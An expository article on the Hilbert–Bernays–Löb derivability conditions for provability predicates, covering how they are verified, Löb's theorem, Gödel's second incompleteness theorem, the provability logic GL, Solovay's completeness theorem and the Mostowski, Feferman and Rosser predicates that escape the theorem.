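# The Hilbert–Bernays–Löb derivability conditions for provability predicates

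## What the three conditions say and how to verify them

The Hilbert–Bernays–Löb derivability conditions are three requirements on a formula of arithmetic that expresses provability in a formal theory. If the formula meets them, Löb's theorem and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (no consistent and sufficiently strong theory proves its own consistency) each follow in about a dozen lines. Almost all the work is in showing that a given formula meets the conditions. They belong to mathematical logic but are also used in the theory of artificial agents, because Löb's theorem poses a problem for an agent that acts only on proofs when it has to judge a successor that reasons the way it does.

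### Proofs as numbers

A formal theory consists of a language, some axioms and some rules of inference. The standard one for the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for addition and multiplication and a scheme of induction. A proof in such a theory is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, such as modus ponens (from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ). If a computer can recognise the axioms, it can check any alleged proof line by line. From here on, T is a consistent theory with computer-recognisable axioms that include those of PA, and T ⊢ φ means that T proves φ.

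Gödel assigned a number, called a Gödel number, to every formula and every finite list of formulas. Operations on symbols, such as substituting a term for a variable or adding a line to a proof, then become computable functions on numbers, which can be defined in arithmetic. Each number n also has a name in the theory, the numeral n̄, which is s(s(…s(0)…)) with n successor signs. We write ⌜φ⌝ for the numeral of the Gödel number of φ.

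Since checking a proof is mechanical, there is a formula Prf(y, x) which expresses that y codes a proof in T of the formula with code x. If the number n codes a proof of φ, then T ⊢ Prf(n̄, ⌜φ⌝); if it doesn't, then T ⊢ ¬Prf(n̄, ⌜φ⌝). The standard provability predicate Pr(x) is ∃y Prf(y, x). Logicians also use "provability predicate" more widely, for any formula Pr(x) such that PA proves Pr(⌜φ⌝) exactly when T proves φ, and some of these behave very differently from the standard one. The usual shorthand for Pr(⌜φ⌝) is □φ, read "φ is provable". This is slightly misleading, since □φ contains a numeral for the code of φ, not φ itself.

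A Σ1 sentence has the form "some number passes a given mechanical check". Every quantifier inside the check is bounded ("for all i below j"), so a computer always finishes it. In its standard form, □φ is a Σ1 sentence. "Some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes" is another, but its negation, Goldbach's conjecture, is not of this form. T proves every true Σ1 sentence, because some number passes the check and T can reproduce the check for that number. This property is called Σ1-completeness.

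The last tool is the diagonal lemma. For every formula θ(x) there is a sentence δ, a fixed point of θ, such that

T ⊢ δ ↔ θ(⌜δ⌝).

To build it, let β(x) express "θ holds of the code of the formula obtained by replacing the variable in formula number x with the numeral for x", and let δ be β(⌜β⌝). The formula that δ describes is then δ itself. When θ is ¬Pr(x), the lemma yields Gödel's sentence G, with T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. T does not prove G, because if it did, it would also prove □G and therefore ¬G, and so would be inconsistent. Since G is unprovable in T and PA already proves the equivalence, G is true.

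### The three conditions

- D1: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- D2: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

Here φ and ψ are arbitrary sentences. D1 requires that whenever T proves φ, T also proves that φ is provable. D2 requires T to prove that if φ and φ → ψ are provable, then so is ψ, which means that T proves closure of the provable sentences under modus ponens. D3 formalizes D1 within T. It requires T to prove "if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable" for every φ, including those that have no proof in T.

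D1 is the rule that if T proves φ, then T proves □φ. It does not imply that T proves the sentence φ → □φ, which is false when φ is true but unprovable in T. For example, the Gödel sentence G of PA is true but unprovable in PA, so G → □G is false, and PA cannot prove it because PA proves only truths. Some consistent theories with false axioms do prove φ → □φ for every φ. One is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, which proves □φ for every φ. T does prove φ → □φ when φ is a Σ1 sentence, and D3 follows because □φ is itself Σ1.

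The conditions took about 25 years to reach this form. In his 1931 paper, Gödel only sketched a proof of the second theorem, arguing that his proof of the first was elementary enough to carry out inside the theory itself. He announced a detailed proof for a later paper but never published one. Hilbert and Bernays gave the first detailed proof in 1939, in the second volume of their *Grundlagen der Mathematik*, using a somewhat different set of conditions. Kurahashi's *A note on derivability conditions* (2019) credits them with D1 and D2 and Martin Löb with D3. The diagonal lemma also supplies a sentence H with T ⊢ H ↔ □H, which asserts its own provability where G denies it. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether H is provable. The two-line argument about G has no counterpart for H, so the answer was not obvious. Löb proved in 1955 that H is provable, and his proof needed D3.

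### Verifying them for the standard predicate

D1 is the easiest condition to verify. Suppose T ⊢ φ, and let n be the code of a proof of φ in T. Checking this proof is a finite computation that T can reproduce, so T ⊢ Prf(n̄, ⌜φ⌝). Hence T ⊢ ∃y Prf(y, ⌜φ⌝), which is T ⊢ □φ.

This relies on Σ1-completeness, which is proved by induction on the structure of formulas. T proves true equations between particular numbers by calculation. It proves a true conjunction by proving both parts, and a true disjunction by proving a part that is true. A bounded statement such as "for all i below 5" is equivalent to a conjunction of five instances. A true existential statement has a particular number as a witness, so T proves the instance for that number and then infers the existential statement.

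For D2, a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ, with ψ added as a last line by modus ponens, is a proof of ψ. T has to prove this for all codes of proofs at once, so checking particular numbers is no longer enough. The proof uses general facts about finite sequences, for instance that any two have a concatenation and that each line keeps its justification in the longer list, which T proves by induction.

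D3 is where the pages go. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a textbook chapter, puts the work at "about a dozen pages of tedious tinkering" and leaves it out. The plan is to prove something more general, provable Σ1-completeness:

T ⊢ σ → □σ for every Σ1 sentence σ.

Since □φ is itself a Σ1 sentence, D3 is the case where σ is □φ. The natural way to prove the general statement is to repeat, inside T, the induction just described, but the induction must cover formulas with free variables as well as sentences. The sentence □φ is ∃y Prf(y, ⌜φ⌝), and y is free in Prf(y, ⌜φ⌝), so a hypothesis about simpler sentences does not cover that formula. Working inside T, we also cannot pick out a witness and write down its numeral as in the proof of D1, because we have assumed only that some such y exists.

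So the induction has to run over formulas with free variables, and that takes a new piece of notation. Compare two readings of "if x = 0, then it is provable that x = 0". If ⌜x = 0⌝ is the code of the formula with the letter x in it, the claim is wrong: x may well be 0, but T does not prove the open formula x = 0, which would amount to proving that every number is 0. The intended reading is that if the value of x is 0, then T proves the sentence which has the numeral for that value in place of the letter. Logicians mark this with a dot. The term ⌜σ(ẋ)⌝ stands for a function of x: given the number n, it returns the code of σ(n̄). The statement to prove is now

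T ⊢ σ(x) → Pr(⌜σ(ẋ)⌝) for every Σ1 formula σ(x),

with as many variables as necessary. If σ has no free variables, this is provable Σ1-completeness as stated above.

Addition illustrates the base cases. T proves by induction on y, for all x and z together, that z = x + y implies Pr(⌜ż = ẋ + ẏ⌝). For y = 0 the assumption reduces to z = x, and T proves n̄ = n̄ + 0 for every n. Suppose the claim holds for y, and let z = x + s(y). Then z = s(x) + y, so the hypothesis, applied to s(x) instead of x, gives Pr(⌜ż = s(ẋ) + ẏ⌝). Since T proves in general that s(x) + y = x + s(y), Pr(⌜ż = ẋ + s(ẏ)⌝) follows. Multiplication needs a similar argument with an extra layer.

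The remaining steps follow the form of the formula:

- *Conjunction.* T proves α → (β → α ∧ β). Apply D1 to this theorem and D2 twice, and the provability of α and of β yields that of α ∧ β. Disjunction is simpler still.
- *Existential quantifier.* Suppose α(y) holds for some y. By hypothesis Pr(⌜α(ẏ)⌝). T proves α(y) → ∃yα(y), so ∃yα(y) is provable too. It did not matter which y it was, and this is exactly what the free variables were for.
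- *Bounded universal quantifier.* T argues by induction on the bound. Below 0 there is nothing to prove. If α holds for all numbers below y + 1, then it holds for all numbers below y and for y itself, and T joins the two proofs as in the case of conjunction.

The argument has no step for an unbounded "for all", and no such step could work in general. If α(n) holds for every n, the hypothesis supplies a proof of α(0̄), another of α(1̄), and so on, but not a proof of ∀xα(x) itself. So the argument does not establish φ → □φ for every φ, which the example of G rules out. G is equivalent to the universal statement "no number codes a proof of G".

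### A shortcut

Looking back over the induction, one notices how little of it depends on what a proof is. Most steps used only D1 and D2, in a version that admits free variables. Wilfried Buchholz turned this into a theorem in his lecture notes. His assumptions, as Kurahashi restates them, are

- if T ⊢ ∀xφ(x), then T ⊢ ∀x Pr(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝);
- T ⊢ ∀x (Pr(⌜φ(ẋ) → ψ(ẋ)⌝) → (Pr(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) → Pr(⌜ψ(ẋ)⌝))).

Any formula Pr that satisfies both assumptions also satisfies provable Σ1-completeness, so D3 follows if Pr is itself Σ1. For the standard predicate, the two assumptions are only slightly harder to verify than D1 and D2. Adding one line of instantiation to a proof of ∀xφ(x) gives a proof of φ(n̄) for each n, and T can prove that this works for every n.

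Kurahashi shows that weaker assumptions are enough, namely ordinary D1 and the rule that if T ⊢ ∀x(φ(x) → ψ(x)), then T ⊢ ∀x(Pr(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) → Pr(⌜ψ(ẋ)⌝)). This rule lets T infer the provability of one formula from that of another that implies it, but it does not let T combine two provable formulas into a provable conjunction. Kurahashi therefore handles whole conjunctions of equations at once. He first uses the MRDP theorem (named after Matiyasevich, Robinson, Davis and Putnam) to reduce every Σ1 formula to the statement that some polynomial equations have a solution, which removes the bounded quantifiers. This leaves disjunctions of conjunctions of equations z = t, and an induction on the terms t, much like the one for addition above, completes the proof.

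This shortens the proof from a dozen pages to about five, but it relies on the MRDP theorem, a deep result, in a form provable in PA, so some of the work moves to proving that theorem. The more useful lesson is that anyone who wants to skip the induction has to check the versions of D1 and D2 with free variables, because some Σ1 provability predicates satisfy D1 and D2 for all sentences and still fail D3.

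### What the machine-checked proofs had to build

It is easy to skip steps in arguments like these, and proof assistants (programs that accept a proof only if every step is explicit) give a fair idea of how much is skipped. Russell O'Connor verified the first incompleteness theorem in the assistant Coq in 2005, but not the second. *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq* explains that a mechanical transformation would have taken him to the second theorem if he had written his proof as a derivation inside PA. His derivation was in Coq, so he couldn't use that transformation. He recommended proving the derivability conditions to reach the second theorem, and named D3 as the hardest to prove.

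*A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (Paulson, 2015) describes the first machine-checked proof of the second incompleteness theorem. Paulson used the proof assistant Isabelle and replaced PA with an equally strong theory of hereditarily finite sets, which are finite sets whose members are also hereditarily finite. Pairs and sequences are easy to define in this theory, so he could code formulas without first developing prime factorisation inside it. The proof is almost 12,400 lines long, and about 4,600 of those lines are for the second theorem.

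To prove D3, Paulson first had to make sense of the dotted variables. He defined a second kind of coding that leaves chosen variables in place, and then a simultaneous substitution that fills them in. This took 330 lines. The supporting facts took over 2,800, mostly for derivations within the set theory, such as proofs that substitution commutes with negation (about 100 lines) or with the operation that adds a member to a set (nearly 150). To avoid more of these derivations, he made substitution a basic rule of the coded proof system.

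Each number has exactly one numeral, but a set can have several names, which creates a problem for the proof. For example, {0, 1} can be written in two ways, depending on which member goes in first. Świerczkowski's exposition, which Paulson followed, used an ordering of all the sets to choose one name for each, but left a gap in the details. Paulson replaced the ordering with a relation between a set and any of its names. He then proved the base case, that x ∈ y implies the provability of the corresponding sentence about names, together with the same claim for x ⊆ y, in a single induction of nearly 340 lines.

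He also found that standard accounts of the dotted notation are misleading. In the companion paper for logicians, *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2014), he works through the theorem y ∈ x ∪ {y}, where first x and then y must be replaced by a name for its value. The language has no function symbol for "the name of x", so textbooks expand it as "some x′ that names x" and keep x as a free variable. But x ranges over all sets, including the code of the variable y, so nothing guarantees that the second substitution leaves the result of the first unchanged. Paulson instead introduces x′ as a new variable and adds "x′ names x" to the assumptions of the derivation. The theory can then prove from that assumption that x′ contains no variables, so the second substitution does not affect it. The slip does not threaten the second incompleteness theorem, but misunderstandings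 of this sort took up a good part of the four months he spent on it.

Popescu and Traytel (2025), in *An Abstract Formalization of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, leave the logic and the coding largely unspecified and ask which assumptions each theorem needs. They derive D1 from the assumption that a formula represents the relation "is a proof of". For the second theorem, the file *Abstract Formulation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* assumes D1, D2 and D3, along with what is needed to form Gödel's sentence, and the proof fits on a page. The file does not verify D3 for any particular theory, so whoever applies the result must do that. Popescu and Traytel do so for hereditarily finite sets in separate files.

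Saitou and Noguchi (2026) later gave a full verification within arithmetic in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*. Like Popescu and Traytel, they begin abstractly. They then construct the standard predicate in the proof assistant Lean and prove all three conditions for it, using provable Σ1-completeness for D3. They reason about an arbitrary model of the axioms rather than writing out derivations inside arithmetic, and then apply the completeness theorem of first-order logic, by which whatever holds in all models of the axioms is provable from them. They still use sets, but encode them as numbers, counting x as a member of y when the x-th binary digit of y is 1.

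Their base theory is weaker than PA. It has induction only for Σ1 formulas, which is enough for D1 to D3. Much weaker theories need a different argument. Whether provable Σ1-completeness holds for S¹₂, a very weak arithmetic, was still an open problem when Saitou and Noguchi wrote, and logicians prove D3 for that theory from a sharper statement about a narrower class of formulas.

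## Deriving Löb's theorem, the second incompleteness theorem and the logic GL

With D1, D2, D3 and the diagonal lemma in hand, one can prove Löb's theorem without looking at the coding again:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The sentence □φ → φ expresses "if T proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, T proves this sentence only for those φ that it already proves, even though anyone who trusts T believes it for every φ.

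### The proof

Fix φ and apply the diagonal lemma to Pr(x) → φ to get a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ.

1. T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → φ)), from 1 by D1.
3. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → φ), from 2 by D2.
4. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ), from 3 by D2.
5. T ⊢ □L → □□L, by D3.
6. T ⊢ □L → □φ, from 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ □L → φ, from 6 and the hypothesis.
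8. T ⊢ L, from 7 and 1.
9. T ⊢ □L, from 8 by D1.
10. T ⊢ φ, from 7 and 9.

Löb gave essentially this proof in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955). An earlier version of his paper treated only Henkin's sentence, and a referee suggested stating the result for every φ.

The referee also suggested a paradox in ordinary language, which Löb printed at the end. Let A be any sentence, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A". Suppose B is true. Since B is the claim that if B is true, so is A, it follows that A is true. We have shown that if B is true, so is A. But that claim is B itself, so B is true, and therefore A is true. This is a form of Curry's paradox, named after the logician Haskell Curry, and it "proves" any sentence without using the word "not".

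L is A with "provable" in place of "true", but the paradox does not carry over to arithmetic, because it uses two principles about truth and D1–D3 supply a counterpart only to the first. The first principle lets us conclude that B is true once we have established B, and its counterpart is D1. The second lets us conclude B from "B is true", and its counterpart would be □L → L. Without it, the proof obtains only □φ from □L (line 6), whereas the paradox obtains A itself from "A is true". The hypothesis that T proves □φ → φ supplies the missing step from □φ to φ for one particular φ, which is then a theorem. If T proved □φ → φ for every φ, every φ would be a theorem and T would be inconsistent.

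### Consistency, Henkin's sentence and trust

Let ⊥ be a fixed falsehood such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥ then expresses that T is consistent. It is also, up to a trivial rewriting, the sentence □⊥ → ⊥. So if T proved ¬□⊥, Löb's theorem with ⊥ for φ would give T ⊢ ⊥. Hence a consistent T does not prove ¬□⊥, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. (There are other ways to express consistency in arithmetic, and D1–D3 do not settle the matter for all of them.)

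For the standard predicate, one can also derive Löb's theorem from the second incompleteness theorem, if the latter has been proved by another route. Suppose T ⊢ □φ → φ. Then T + ¬φ proves ¬□φ. But T proves φ exactly when T + ¬φ is inconsistent, so ¬□φ amounts to the consistency of T + ¬φ. This theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

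Henkin's question can now be answered directly. His sentence H satisfies T ⊢ H ↔ □H, so T ⊢ □H → H, and T ⊢ H by Löb's theorem. The same argument applies to a sentence D that T proves equivalent to "T proves D or T proves ¬D". Since □D implies this disjunction, T ⊢ □D → D, and so T ⊢ D by Löb's theorem.

Such a sentence need not be true. *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) warns against inferring its truth from its provability without further information about T. For example, the consistent theory PA plus "PA is inconsistent" proves □φ for every φ. It therefore proves □⊥ ↔ □□⊥, so □⊥ is a Henkin sentence for this theory, and it is provable there but false.

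The soundness schema, or reflection schema, for T consists of all sentences □φ → φ. If T already proves φ, the corresponding instance follows trivially and adds no reason to believe φ. If T refutes φ, the instance is equivalent in T to ¬□φ, which implies that T is consistent, so T cannot prove it. If T neither proves nor refutes φ, T cannot prove the instance either, by Löb's theorem. For example, PA does not prove the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a true statement about colourings of finite sets. PA therefore does not prove "if PA proves the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, then that theorem holds", although this conditional is true. A stronger theory can prove the soundness schema for PA but, for the same reason, cannot prove its own. This is a serious problem for an agent that acts only on proofs, because it needs instances of the schema to rely on conclusions it has not derived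 itself.

### From the conditions to a modal logic

None of these arguments looked inside □. They used propositional logic and a few rules for moving boxes around, which is exactly what modal logic studies. Modal logic adds an operator □, traditionally read "necessarily", to propositional logic, and uses letters p, q for arbitrary sentences. Saitou and Noguchi match the arithmetical facts with modal principles roughly as follows:

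| Arithmetic | Modal logic |
|---|---|
| D1 | necessitation: from A, infer □A |
| D2 | axiom K: □(p → q) → (□p → □q) |
| D3 | axiom 4: □p → □□p |
| Löb's theorem, formalized | axiom L: □(□p → p) → □p |

The last row needs a proof, because Löb's theorem as stated above is a rule about what T proves, while axiom L corresponds to a sentence that T must prove for each φ. Let ψ be the sentence □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Working inside T, assume □ψ and □(□φ → φ). D3 turns the second assumption into □□(□φ → φ), and together with □ψ and D2 this gives □□φ. D2 also turns □(□φ → φ) into □□φ → □φ, so □φ follows. Hence T ⊢ □ψ → ψ, and Löb's theorem, applied to ψ, gives T ⊢ ψ.

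The axioms of Gödel–Löb logic (GL) are all propositional tautologies and all instances of K and L. Its rules are modus ponens and necessitation. Löb's paper does not mention modal logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, axiom L first appeared in 1963, in a paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics that did not consider arithmetic.

Axiom 4 is missing from the list because GL proves it. Write q for p ∧ □p. Since □q implies □p, GL proves p → (□q → q): given p and □q, we have both p and □p. By necessitation and K,

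GL ⊢ □p → □(□q → q).

By axiom L for q, the right-hand side implies □q, which implies □□p because q implies □p. So GL ⊢ □p → □□p. The same derivation works in arithmetic, so a predicate that satisfies D1, D2 and the formalized Löb's theorem also satisfies D3.

### Self-reference without the diagonal lemma

GL has no Gödel numbers and no diagonal lemma, but it can still determine what many self-referential sentences amount to. Take any sentence G with T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. The implication G → ¬□G gives □G → □¬□G, and axiom 4 gives □G → □□G. Together they yield □G → □⊥. Conversely □⊥ → □G, because ⊥ implies everything. Hence □G and □⊥ are equivalent, and so

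T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□⊥.

Gödel's seemingly self-referential sentence is equivalent to the statement that T is consistent. It also follows that all sentences equivalent to their own unprovability are equivalent to one another.

We can check within GL that ¬□⊥ really is a fixed point of ¬□p, which means proving

GL ⊢ ¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥.

Since ¬□⊥ is □⊥ → ⊥, axiom L with ⊥ for p gives □¬□⊥ → □⊥. Its contrapositive, ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, is the left-to-right direction. Interpreted arithmetically, this is the second incompleteness theorem, proved in T itself, which states that if T is consistent, then T does not prove that T is consistent. The other direction holds because a theory is consistent if there is a sentence it does not prove.

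Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that if every occurrence of p in a modal formula A(p) lies inside a box, there is a formula B without p such that GL ⊢ B ↔ A(B), and B is unique up to provable equivalence. Algorithms can compute B. The fixed point of □p, Henkin's case, is a tautology. The fixed point of □p → q, the form of Löb's sentence L, is □q → q. T therefore proves that L is equivalent to □φ → φ, the sentence that Löb's theorem assumes T proves.

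### Kripke models and a formula GL does not prove

The usual tool for showing that GL does not prove a formula is a Kripke model. A model consists of a set of points called worlds, a relation that determines which worlds are accessible from which, and a choice of which sentence letters are true at each world. The connectives work as usual within each world, and □A is true at a world w exactly when A is true at every world accessible from w.

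For GL the accessibility relation must be transitive and have no infinite ascending chain w₁, w₂, w₃, …, with each world accessible from the one before. In particular, no world is accessible from itself. Under these conditions axiom L holds at every world. Suppose it failed at w, so that □(□p → p) is true there and □p is false. Then p is false at some world accessible from w. Let v be such a world from which no world with p false is accessible. There must be one, since otherwise each such world would have another accessible from it, which by transitivity would also be accessible from w, and we could continue forever. Then p is true at every world accessible from v, so □p is true at v. Since v is accessible from w, □p → p is also true at v. Hence p is true at v, which contradicts the choice of v.

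Suppose a model has a single world w, from which no world is accessible, and p is false at w. The accessibility relation is empty, so it is transitive and has no infinite chain. At w, □p is true because there is no accessible world where p could fail. Since p is false at w, □p → p is also false there, and so GL does not prove it.

A world where everything is provable corresponds to structures that satisfy all the axioms of T along with the false sentence that T is inconsistent. Such structures exist because, by the second incompleteness theorem, T together with □⊥ is consistent.

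Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that this method works for every formula that GL does not prove. Each such formula is false at the root of some finite tree in which a world has access to exactly the worlds above it.

### Solovay's theorem

Do K and L capture everything that arithmetic can prove about provability in this language, or is some principle missing? To ask this precisely, let a realization f assign an arithmetical sentence to each letter. Extend f to all modal formulas by leaving the connectives alone and translating ⊥ as 0 = 1 and □A as Pr(⌜f(A)⌝), where Pr is the standard predicate of PA. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that for every modal formula A,

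GL ⊢ A if and only if PA ⊢ f(A) for every realization f.

For the left-to-right direction, we only need to check the axioms and rules of GL, using D1, D2 and the formalized Löb's theorem. For the other direction, suppose GL does not prove A. We need a realization f such that PA does not prove f(A).

Segerberg's theorem supplies a finite tree with A false at its root. Number its worlds from 1 to N, with 1 for the root, and add a new world 0 below it. Solovay then defines, in arithmetic, a function that climbs this tree. It starts at 0. If n codes a proof that the function does not end up at y, and y is accessible from its current position, it moves to y at step n; otherwise it stays where it is. The definition mentions the function's own final position, which the diagonal lemma makes legitimate. As the tree is finite, the function eventually comes to rest. Let λ(x) be the sentence "the function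 ends up at x". PA proves that exactly one of λ(0), …, λ(N) holds, and two further facts:

- *If y is accessible from x, then PA ⊢ λ(x) → ¬□¬λ(y).* A theorem has arbitrarily long proofs. If ¬λ(y) were provable, the function would meet a proof of it after arriving at x, and would leave.
- *If x is not 0, then PA proves that λ(x) implies the provability of "the function ends up at a world accessible from x".* "The function reaches x" is a Σ1 sentence, so by provable Σ1-completeness its truth implies its provability, and hence it is provable that the function ends at x or further up. But it only moved to x because of a proof that it does not end at x.

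The translation f sends each letter p to the disjunction of all λ(x) for worlds x of the tree where p is true. An induction on formulas then shows, for each x from 1 to N, that PA ⊢ λ(x) → f(B) if B is true at x and PA ⊢ λ(x) → ¬f(B) if B is false there. The induction step for □ uses the two facts above.

Since A is false at 1, PA ⊢ λ(1) → ¬f(A). If PA proved f(A), it would prove ¬λ(1), and the function would leave 0. It would have moved to its final value because of a proof that it does not end there, so PA would have proved something false. But PA proves only truths, so the function never leaves 0, and PA does not prove f(A).

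In Solovay's construction for the one-world countermodel to □p → p, the tree consists of 0 and 1, and the function moves from 0 to 1 exactly if PA proves ¬λ(1). So λ(0), the sentence that the function stays at 0, is equivalent to "PA does not prove λ(0)", which makes it Gödel's sentence again. The letter p is true at no world, so its translation is the empty disjunction, ⊥. The construction therefore turns □p → p into □⊥ → ⊥, the consistency of PA, which PA does not prove.

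Larger trees can require other kinds of sentences. Icard and Joosten (2020), in *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations*, show that if the letters may only stand for sentences built from ⊥, □ and the connectives, such as ¬□⊥ or □□⊥, PA proves all translations of some formulas that GL does not prove. The resulting logic is that of finite chains of worlds, without branching. Solovay's function yields sentences outside this class because its path depends on which of several proofs comes first.

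For four decades, every proof of the theorem used self-referential sentences in this way. Pakhomov (2017), in *Solovay's Completeness without Fixed Points*, gave what he believed to be the first proof that constructs its sentences explicitly, although it still relies on the second incompleteness theorem. One of his examples uses the smallest code x of a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and the height of the tallest tower of powers of 2 that fits below x. Let u be the sentence that such an x exists and the height is odd, and let v be the sentence that such an x exists and the height is even. Both are false because PA is consistent, and they contradict each other. Yet PA cannot disprove that each is separately consistent with PA. This refutes the modal principle that if u and v are each consistent, so is their conjunction.

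*Solovay's Construction via Proof Search* (Becker and Sierra Miranda, 2026) keeps the climbing function but replaces the Kripke model. It treats the search for a proof of A as a game between a verifier and a refuter. If GL does not prove A, the refuter has a winning strategy, which forms a finite tree, and the function climbs that tree instead. The method also works for a logic with two boxes that no class of Kripke frames characterizes. Saitou and Noguchi completed a computer-checked proof of Solovay's theorem in Lean in April 2025, the first, as far as they know.

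The theorem holds for many theories besides PA, since a modest amount of arithmetic is enough as long as the theory proves no false Σ1 sentences. It fails for PA plus "PA is inconsistent", which proves a false Σ1 sentence and also proves □⊥, which GL does not prove. Sevilla Molina states a uniform version for PA in *Solovay's theorems of arithmetical adequacy for GL*, where a single realization f works for all formulas at once, so that PA proves f(A) only if GL proves A.

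### What decidability buys

An algorithm can decide whether GL proves any given modal formula, although no algorithm can decide whether PA proves any given arithmetical sentence. The algorithm for GL searches trees up to a depth set by the formula, and if none of them makes the formula false at the root, GL proves it. The memory required grows only polynomially with the formula's length, but the running time may grow much faster.

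By Solovay's theorem, the algorithm decides whether PA proves every translation of a formula A. If GL does not prove A, PA may still prove f(A) for some particular f. But a formula without letters has only one translation, so the algorithm decides whether PA proves it. For example, PA does not prove □□⊥ → □⊥, which says that if PA proves that PA is inconsistent, then PA is inconsistent. This formula fails in a model with two worlds, where only the second is accessible from the first and none is accessible from the second. At the first world □□⊥ is true and □⊥ is false, so GL does not prove the formula, and therefore neither does PA.

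The restriction to propositional formulas is essential. Valery Vardanyan proved in 1986 that once the modal language has quantifiers, no algorithm can list the formulas whose translations PA always proves, let alone decide whether a given formula is one of them.

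## How to tell when a predicate escapes the theorem

The proof of the second incompleteness theorem from D1–D3 shows that a consistent theory T does not prove ¬□⊥ if □ satisfies all three conditions. This is narrower than the summary people often give, "no consistent theory proves its own consistency". Some formulas hold of exactly the theorems of T, yet T proves ¬□⊥ when □ is defined by one of them.

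This is possible because two formulas can agree on every number without T being able to prove that they do. Each provability predicate in this section agrees with the standard one if T is consistent. The two could differ only if T were inconsistent, and T cannot prove its own consistency.

### Dropping one condition at a time

Without D1 the theorem fails trivially. Let Pr(x) be x ≠ x, which holds of nothing. T refutes every sentence □φ, so D2 and D3 hold, and T also proves ¬□⊥. For T = PA, Kurahashi gives a less trivial example, the standard provability predicate of Robinson's arithmetic (Q), a weak theory without induction. It satisfies D2 and D3, and PA proves that Q is consistent, but D1 fails because PA proves sentences that Q does not. A provability predicate for T satisfies D1 by definition, so neither formula is one, and a predicate that is one can escape the theorem only by violating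 D2 or D3.

Andrzej Mostowski found a simple predicate that violates D2. Let ⊥ be the sentence 0 ≠ 0, and let □ᴹφ stand for "φ is provable in T, and φ is not the sentence ⊥". Since T is consistent, ⊥ is not a theorem, so the extra clause excludes nothing. PA proves ¬□ᴹ⊥ immediately from the definition. D3 holds because □ᴹφ is a Σ1 sentence, so its truth implies its provability, and because □ᴹφ is never the sentence ⊥.

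To see why D2 fails, let ⊤ be 0 = 0 and consider the instance

□ᴹ(⊤ → ⊥) → (□ᴹ⊤ → □ᴹ⊥).

T proves □ᴹ⊤ and refutes □ᴹ⊥, so if it proved this instance of D2, it would also prove ¬□ᴹ(⊤ → ⊥). Because ⊤ → ⊥ is a different sentence from ⊥, □ᴹ(⊤ → ⊥) is equivalent to □(⊤ → ⊥), where □ is the standard predicate, and hence to □⊥. T would then prove ¬□⊥, the standard statement of its consistency, which it cannot do. The instance is still true, because T does not prove ⊤ → ⊥.

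Solomon Feferman's 1960 predicate violates D3. It keeps the usual definition of a proof but describes the axioms differently. Let T be PA, and call a number v an axiom if it codes an axiom in the usual sense and the axioms with codes up to v are consistent together. This describes the same axioms, because PA is consistent. PA also proves that each of them meets the new description, since it proves the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, and if v is the largest, the axioms up to v are consistent, so the proof cannot end in a contradiction. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves ¬□⊥ for the new predicate.

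D2 and provable Σ1-completeness both hold for Feferman's predicate, but the usual proof of D3 fails because □φ is no longer a Σ1 sentence. Checking whether a sentence is an axiom now requires checking that no proof derives a contradiction from certain axioms, and this search has no bound. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) reports that T never proves its consistency if the description of its axioms is Σ1.

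### Rosser's predicate and the order of proofs

J. Barkley Rosser's predicate of 1936 is Σ1, and he did not design it to escape the second theorem. Gödel had needed an assumption stronger than consistency to show that T does not refute his sentence G, and Rosser wanted to manage with consistency alone. A formula is provable in Rosser's sense if it has a proof and no number up to the code of that proof codes a proof of its negation:

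∃y (Prf(y, x) ∧ ∀z ≤ y ¬Prf(z, neg(x))),

where neg(x) is the code of the negation of formula x. Write □ᴿφ for this. Suppose T proves ¬φ, and let n be the code of a proof. PA can check the numbers up to n one by one and verify that none codes a proof of φ. Any proof of φ would thus come too late, so PA proves ¬□ᴿφ. With ⊥ for φ, this is ¬□ᴿ⊥.

So no Rosser predicate satisfies both D2 and D3. Which condition fails depends on the order of the proofs, and one can reorder the proofs without changing which formulas are provable. According to *Visibility Theory* (2026), logicians long regarded Rosser predicates as badly behaved, largely because nobody knew which condition failed. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi, 2019) surveys the answers. David Guaspari and Robert Solovay found Rosser predicates that violate both conditions. Claudio Bernardi and Franco Montagna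 found one that satisfies D2, and Toshiyasu Arai found one that satisfies D2 and another that satisfies D3.

The following construction gives a Rosser predicate □ᴿ that satisfies D2. List the theorems of T in the usual order of their proofs until the formulas listed so far contradict one another by propositional logic alone. If that happens, choose an assignment of truth values that makes all the formulas before that point true. Then list all formulas, placing each one that is true under the assignment before its negation and each one that is false after its negation. Since T is consistent, this second stage never begins, but T cannot prove that, so the proof of D2 in T has to cover both cases. If the stage never begins, □ᴿ coincides with □. If it does, the Rosser-provable formulas are exactly those true under the assignment. In both cases, T can prove that the Rosser-provable formulas are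 closed under modus ponens.

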